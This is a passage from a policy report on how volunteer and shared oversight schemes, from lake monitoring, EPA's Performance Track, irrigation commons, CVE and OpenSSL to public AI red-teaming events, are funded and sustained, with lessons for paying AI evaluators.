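Volunteers can do some of this testing. In Florida's LAKEWATCH programme, which the University of Florida started in 1986, residents measure their lake's clarity and collect water samples every month. University staff train them and analyse the samples. In 2002, the programme's founder, Daniel Canfield, and colleagues compared the volunteers' data with professionals' and found close agreement. Canfield had an interest in that result, but it is plausible because the volunteers follow a simple routine and leave the difficult chemistry to a laboratory.

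Volunteers work for free, but someone has to pay for their training, the laboratory and coordination. A hypothetical programme has 300 volunteers and replaces the quarter who leave each year. If each of the 75 replacements needs five hours of staff time, and every volunteer needs another four hours of support a year, the programme needs 1,575 staff hours a year, roughly one full-time job. At $90,000 a year, that is $300 per volunteer before any laboratory costs.

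A funder could cut the coordinator's post and see little harm before the next budget. With nobody recruiting, the programme would still have 225 volunteers after one year, but only 95 after four.

Volunteers who evaluate AI would need more support than this, because their tests require expert judgement and change with each generation of models. Volunteers who maintain shared software also depend on paid coordination.

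### Performance Track

EPA launched Performance Track in June 2000, at the end of the Clinton administration, and it grew under President Bush. Individual facilities, such as factories, could join, as well as whole companies. EPA called it the "gold standard" among its partnership programmes, a phrase Fathom later used for its proposed seal of approval for AI companies.

Taxpayers paid for Performance Track. In 2006 it had about 28 full-time staff and $2.2 million for grants and contracts. If each employee cost $130,000, the total was about $5.8 million, or $14,000 for each of the 417 facilities that were members in January 2007.

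In a 2007 evaluation, *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value*, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that neither side was getting all it had been promised.

| Part of the deal | The promise | The result |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental goals | Two to four goals beyond the law, over three years | 2 of 30 facilities met all their goals; most of the others met about half |
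| Management | A working system for reducing environmental harm | EPA's first visits often found inadequate systems, so it began requiring outside assessments |
| Obeying the law | A sustained record of compliance | 20 of 500 facilities listed in a federal database had current significant violations |
| Fewer inspections | Low priority for routine inspections | 11 of 57 states and territories took part, though states do most inspections |
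| Recognition | Public praise from EPA | Members valued this and working with EPA most |

The goals were meant to be difficult, so missing some did not necessarily mean failure. Facilities in the watchdog's random sample of 40 had improved by 16% on average in the areas they had chosen. But members reported their own progress, and EPA did not verify the reports and visited only about 10% of members each year. A facility could also cut its water use and report that success while polluting more in an area it had not chosen.

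Of the 27 sampled member facilities that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than the average for their industries. But one member had faced 20 formal enforcement actions in five years, and by August 2006 EPA had never asked any facility to leave the programme because of violations. The programme's staff replied that the federal databases contained errors and that many apparent violations would disappear on closer examination.

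*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) was more critical, although EPA had partly funded the research. It found no evidence that members were top environmental performers. Members stood out mainly for their willingness to work with government and community groups. This is compatible with the watchdog's finding, because a facility can be cleaner than the industry average without being cleaner than similar facilities that never joined. A member may also have been just as clean before joining.

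Coglianese and Nash also describe a trade-off between the size of the rewards and the number of members. A government that offers valuable privileges has to set strict conditions, so few companies will qualify or apply. It can relax the conditions if it offers little more than praise, but then membership means less. EPA had estimated that 5,000 American facilities met at least some of the basic criteria, yet Performance Track had only 547 members when it closed. Five organisations, including the US Postal Service, ran 142 of those facilities.

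Rewarding AI developers with legal protection would involve the same trade-off, and generous protection would be dangerous without independent checks. When California's legislature dropped such protection from SB 813, it made a lenient certificate less harmful but also less attractive to developers.

### Why Performance Track closed

On 25 February 2009 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that significantly cut Performance Track's budget. On 16 March EPA's new administrator, Lisa Jackson, halted the programme. EPA's *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009) formally ended it on 14 May and also ended members' low priority for inspections.

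Politics and poor results both seem to have played a part in ending Performance Track. Shiffman (2009), in *Obama expected to kill key Bush EPA program*, reported that the Bush administration had heavily promoted the programme. Environmental groups had long complained that it rewarded companies with weaker regulation. According to the Daily Herald, EPA said it would evaluate and refine the programme's ideas to develop a stronger system. The watchdog's report, by then two years old, had given critics good arguments, but the previous administration had kept the programme going after receiving it, and it took a change of government for EPA to act.

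EPA hired RAND in August 2008 to carry out its latest evaluation of the programme, then asked it to work faster so that the results could inform budget decisions. Jackson halted the programme before RAND had finished. RAND's report, *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (Hassell, Clancy and colleagues, 2010), found that the programme had mixed success. It recommended that EPA keep experimenting with voluntary programmes but find new ways to validate companies' performance independently. RAND did not evaluate the programme's environmental impact or the decision to close it.

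The members had their own association, which held a yearly conference with EPA. The association could have kept organising meetings, but only the government could offer fewer inspections or an official endorsement. Members also had no binding agreement like the one that let unions take clothing brands to arbitration in Bangladesh.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness, because it is closely tied to one president and a successor could abandon it without asking Congress. AI developers could continue to hire evaluators, but they would lose the political reason to do so. The next government might want to keep a programme, but only if it had independently checked results and preferably a law behind it.

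### Irrigators who pay for their own monitors

Some shared schemes have lasted for centuries without grants. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined how people manage shared resources such as water and pasture. In 1435, 84 farmers near Valencia in Spain met to write down the rules for the two canals that watered their fields. Valencia's farmers still elect canal officials, pay for canal patrols and take disputes to their own weekly water court.

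Monitoring can require very little effort when farmers take turns using the water. The farmer whose turn is ending may want a few more minutes, but the next farmer is waiting nearby, and each can easily watch the other. In some irrigation associations in the Philippines, members must also do weeks of work every year as a condition of getting water.

Fines can pay part of the cost of oversight. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows on the common pasture kept half of each fine. The PCAOB can't add its fines to its own budget. Törbel could probably risk giving its official a financial incentive to punish people because everyone knew him and could see the cows.

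Ostrom picked many of her cases because they had lasted, so they have the same bias as the studies of surviving partnerships. But she also examined failures, including Turkish fisheries where fishers could not agree on rules or enforce them. Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed 91 studies of similar schemes and found that the evidence mostly supported her principles, which include clear limits on who may use the resource, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and rise for repeat offenders.

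Frontier AI has one of these advantages, since it is easy to list the few companies involved. But it lacks most of the others:

- **Cheap monitoring.** A farmer can see a neighbour taking too much water, while a developer's most important decisions take place inside its own systems.
- **Harm to the people who pay.** Stolen water leaves another member's field dry. An AI accident may mostly hurt people outside the industry.
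- **Small, certain penalties.** Irrigators can fine a member for a first offence and raise the fine for the next. METR can publish a criticism or stop working with a company, but it can't fine anyone.
- **Slow change.** Rules for sharing a canal can stay useful for generations, whereas evaluators need new tests every year.

Fines would not solve the funding problem either. An inspectorate that kept half of each fine, as Törbel's official did, would have to collect Illinois's maximum penalty of $3 million 16 times a year to pay for six AAL-3 audits. If developers obeyed the law, the inspectorate would raise nothing. Valencia's farmers avoid this problem by paying their monitors whether or not anyone breaks the rules.

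The irrigators also depended on government, for recognition rather than grants. Ostrom found that long-lived schemes usually needed the authorities to accept the users' right to make and enforce their own rules, as Spain does with Valencia's water court. An association of AI developers could ask for similar recognition, but its members would be judging risks that fall mainly on people who have no vote in the association.

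## CVE and OpenSSL: shared security work resting on volunteers and one contract

Volunteers can test Florida's lakes because a university pays for the laboratory and the coordination. Software security also combines volunteer work with central funding, on a much larger scale. Hundreds of organisations contribute at their own expense to CVE, the world's main catalogue of software flaws, but the US government funds the office that runs it through a single contract. OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, received almost no donations until a serious flaw in it became public in 2014.

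### How the catalogue works

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which began in 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw a number and a short description. If a supplier's warning and a security scanner show the same number, a customer knows both refer to the same flaw.

More than 450 organisations can assign these numbers. Most are software companies that cover their own products, and the programme doesn't pay them. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the American government, runs the programme with funding from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A board of 24 people, mostly from American software vendors, advises the programme. One of them, Tod Beardsley, calls CVE a "volunteer effort" on the blog of the security firm runZero.

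Much of this effort is in-kind support, since many contributors work on CVE as part of their paid jobs. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* gives a forecast of 96,000 new entries for 2026. If each takes an hour to check and write up, that is more than 50 years of full-time work, but it is spread across so many companies that few would notice the cost. Companies also take part because they would rather describe flaws in their own products than let someone else do it.

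### The contract that nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its funding for CVE would run out the next day. It warned the CVE board that a break in service would harm national databases, incident response and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. CISA extended the contract that night. The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension ran for 11 months, to March 2026. The contract also covered other MITRE work, and CVE's annual budget is not public, so the programme's yearly cost can't be worked out from that sum.

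Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, later said there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue" that the agency resolved in time. He may be right, but a lapse in the contract would have harmed users just as much whether the cause was administrative delay or lack of money.

Alternatives appeared almost at once. Some board members announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation to reduce the program's reliance on one government, and Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering system, The Stack reported. The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own vulnerability database. The security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the system faltered.

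A second catalogue is a useful backup, but several competing ones would bring back the confusion that CVE was meant to end. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* therefore proposes a single successor, the Global Vulnerability Catalog, funded by several governments, philanthropies and industry. Countries could build their own services on top of it.

CISA wanted to stay in charge of the CVE Program, and Nick Andersen, its head of cybersecurity, argued for this in September 2025 in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*. The Record reported that the agency also argued that other possible stewards would have conflicts of interest, including a motive to play down flaws that could hurt them financially. This is a fair objection to letting software companies run the catalogue, but it is weaker against a fund with many contributors. Relying on a single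 government also has risks.

### What had changed by late 2026

In January 2026 the CVE board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that CISA had previously paid for CVE with money left over in its budget and would now fund it first. The foundation began reconsidering its plans.

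The new contract's terms are secret, even from the board. One member repeatedly asked to see the contract, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections. So outsiders can't tell how long the money will last or whether it has kept up with the workload. More than 67,000 new entries had appeared by mid-September 2026, partly because AI helps people find flaws.

CISA published a plan that month for improving the entries, but it sets no deadlines. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes several sceptical experts, including Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers. Alrich said that a large and growing share of new entries don't identify the affected product in a form that computers can read. A security scanner may then miss a flaw that is already in the catalogue. CVE kept its funding, but funding alone won't keep its entries reliable as their number rises.

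Congress has considered writing the CVE programme into law. An amendment to the annual defence bill would put CISA formally in charge, with a board of at most 15 members. CVE money would remain available until spent instead of expiring with the fiscal year, and CISA could accept voluntary foreign contributions. Congress would still have to provide the money. CISA officials warned against rules that would make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

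Beardsley would welcome a board with real authority, but worries that formal American control could drive other countries to build their own systems. The House did not vote on the amendment in June because it rejected the rules for debating the whole bill. It later passed a version of the bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's work on software flaws, was also leaving the agency, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

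### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections between computers, such as those between a browser and a bank's website. In April 2014 researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon disclosed Heartbleed, a programming mistake in OpenSSL that could expose passwords and other secrets held on a server. It had been in released versions for two years. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

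Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wrote in the week Heartbleed was disclosed that the foundation normally received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from consulting and support contracts, but had never taken in $1 million in a year. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. Clients paid for help with their own problems, which left little money for checking old code. After the disclosure, the public gave about $9,000 in a week, mostly in small sums.

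Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, a total of at least $3.9 million, and more companies soon joined. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and supported other neglected projects.

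The initiative lasted about six years before the Open Source Security Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, replaced it in 2020. In December 2021, a severe flaw emerged in Log4j, a widely used tool maintained by volunteers. The new foundation drew up a plan costing about $150 million over two years. A few large companies initially pledged $30 million, a fifth of the total.

Each company had good reason to contribute, since $100,000 was trivial for Google and its own systems depended on this software. But in both cases the large sums came only after a serious flaw had embarrassed the industry. A fund for AI evaluators might follow the same pattern, yet it would need money for routine testing in years when nothing goes wrong.

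### Burnout and reports written by AI

Many of the maintainers who look after shared software still work for free. Tidelift, a company that pays some of them, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024. About 60% were unpaid, and a similar share had quit a project or considered quitting. These figures could be too high, because Tidelift's business depends on persuading companies that maintainers need money, and frustrated maintainers may be more likely to answer the survey.

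Individual cases suggest the problem is real. In 2022 the maintainer of XZ Utils, a file-compression tool, told users that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. A helpful newcomer gradually took over much of the work, then hid malicious code in the software. A Microsoft engineer discovered the code by chance in March 2024, before most systems had installed the affected versions.

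AI has added to maintainers' work by making it easy to produce plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had offered rewards for genuine flaws since 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 of them. According to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15% of reports before 2025 described a real flaw. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Three or four people typically examined each report, for half an hour to three hours.

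If three people each spend an hour on every report, curl's team needs 20 hours to find one real flaw when 15% of reports are genuine, and 60 hours when 5% are. The team stopped offering rewards for reporting flaws at the end of January 2026 to discourage careless reports. An outside fund had paid the rewards, so the team was short of time to read reports rather than money for rewards.

AI can also find real flaws. In 2025 one researcher used AI tools to produce a list of problems in curl that led to about 50 fixes. By the spring of 2026 Stenberg was seeing fewer worthless reports but many more good ones, and spending hours a day on them. A good report takes longer to deal with than a worthless one because someone also has to fix the flaw.

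### Public tests of AI models

The best-known volunteer test of AI took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. About 2,240 people tried to make eight language models misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped organise the event, and the White House supported it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

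Participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models and succeeded in about 15% of them. They were especially good at getting models to answer sums incorrectly. But each session lasted only 50 minutes, so if everyone took part once, the event provided about 1,870 hours of testing, roughly one person's working year. The organisers published their full report the following spring, after developers had released newer models.

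Later exercises were more specialised. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had to show that a flaw contradicted the model's documentation or was missing from it, and a panel awarded cash for the best reports. This was closer to how security researchers report software flaws. Late that year, Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence recruited more than 300 people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including in local languages. Volunteers suited this work because a small evaluator in California would struggle to employ native speakers of so many languages.

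NIST also tried red-teaming with outsiders at a security conference in October 2024, where participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the results. Volunteers in a government test can have no say over whether their findings are made public.

Organisers have also begun to offer larger prizes. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan ran a competition with Britain's AI Security Institute in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate AI agents. More than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The prizes came to about $170,000, or less than $3 for each success, but many successes used similar methods, and the figure leaves out the cost of running the competition and judging the entries.

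Volunteers can also end up working for a business for free. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project by students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one, and their votes produced a popular ranking. In April 2025 a group of researchers reported that the site had let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The next month the project, by then a company, raised $100 million from investors. The site's operators disputed parts of the criticism, but the developers benefited from private testing that the volunteers knew little about.

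### What volunteers can and can't do

| Task | Can volunteers do it? | What it needs besides volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round a public chatbot's safeguards | Yes | Legal protection; staff to check reports |
| Finding bias in many languages and cultures | Yes, often better than specialists | Consistent scoring |
| Writing difficult test questions | Yes, for a while | Experts to check answers; secrecy; regular replacements |
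| Repeating a test on every new model | Only with a permanent organiser | Computing and paid coordination |
| Testing unreleased models or internal monitoring | Rarely | A contract, secure access and several weeks of full-time work |
| Testing for help with biological or nuclear weapons | No, except for the harmless parts | Vetted specialists; sometimes security clearances |
| Investigating an incident inside a developer | No | Confidential records and staff interviews |

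Volunteers' work still needs checking. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the very hard test questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 experts, with $500,000 in prizes. The research group FutureHouse later estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. That estimate is uncertain too, because FutureHouse used its own AI system for part of the check, but even half that error rate would make it hard to compare the best models.

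Volunteers would probably be most useful in a permanent public system for reporting flaws in AI models, similar to CVE. If it received 100 reports a week and each took three hours to check, the checking would take 300 hours a week, or about eight full-time staff. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.2 million a year, slightly more than one AAL-2 audit, even if volunteers found every flaw for free.
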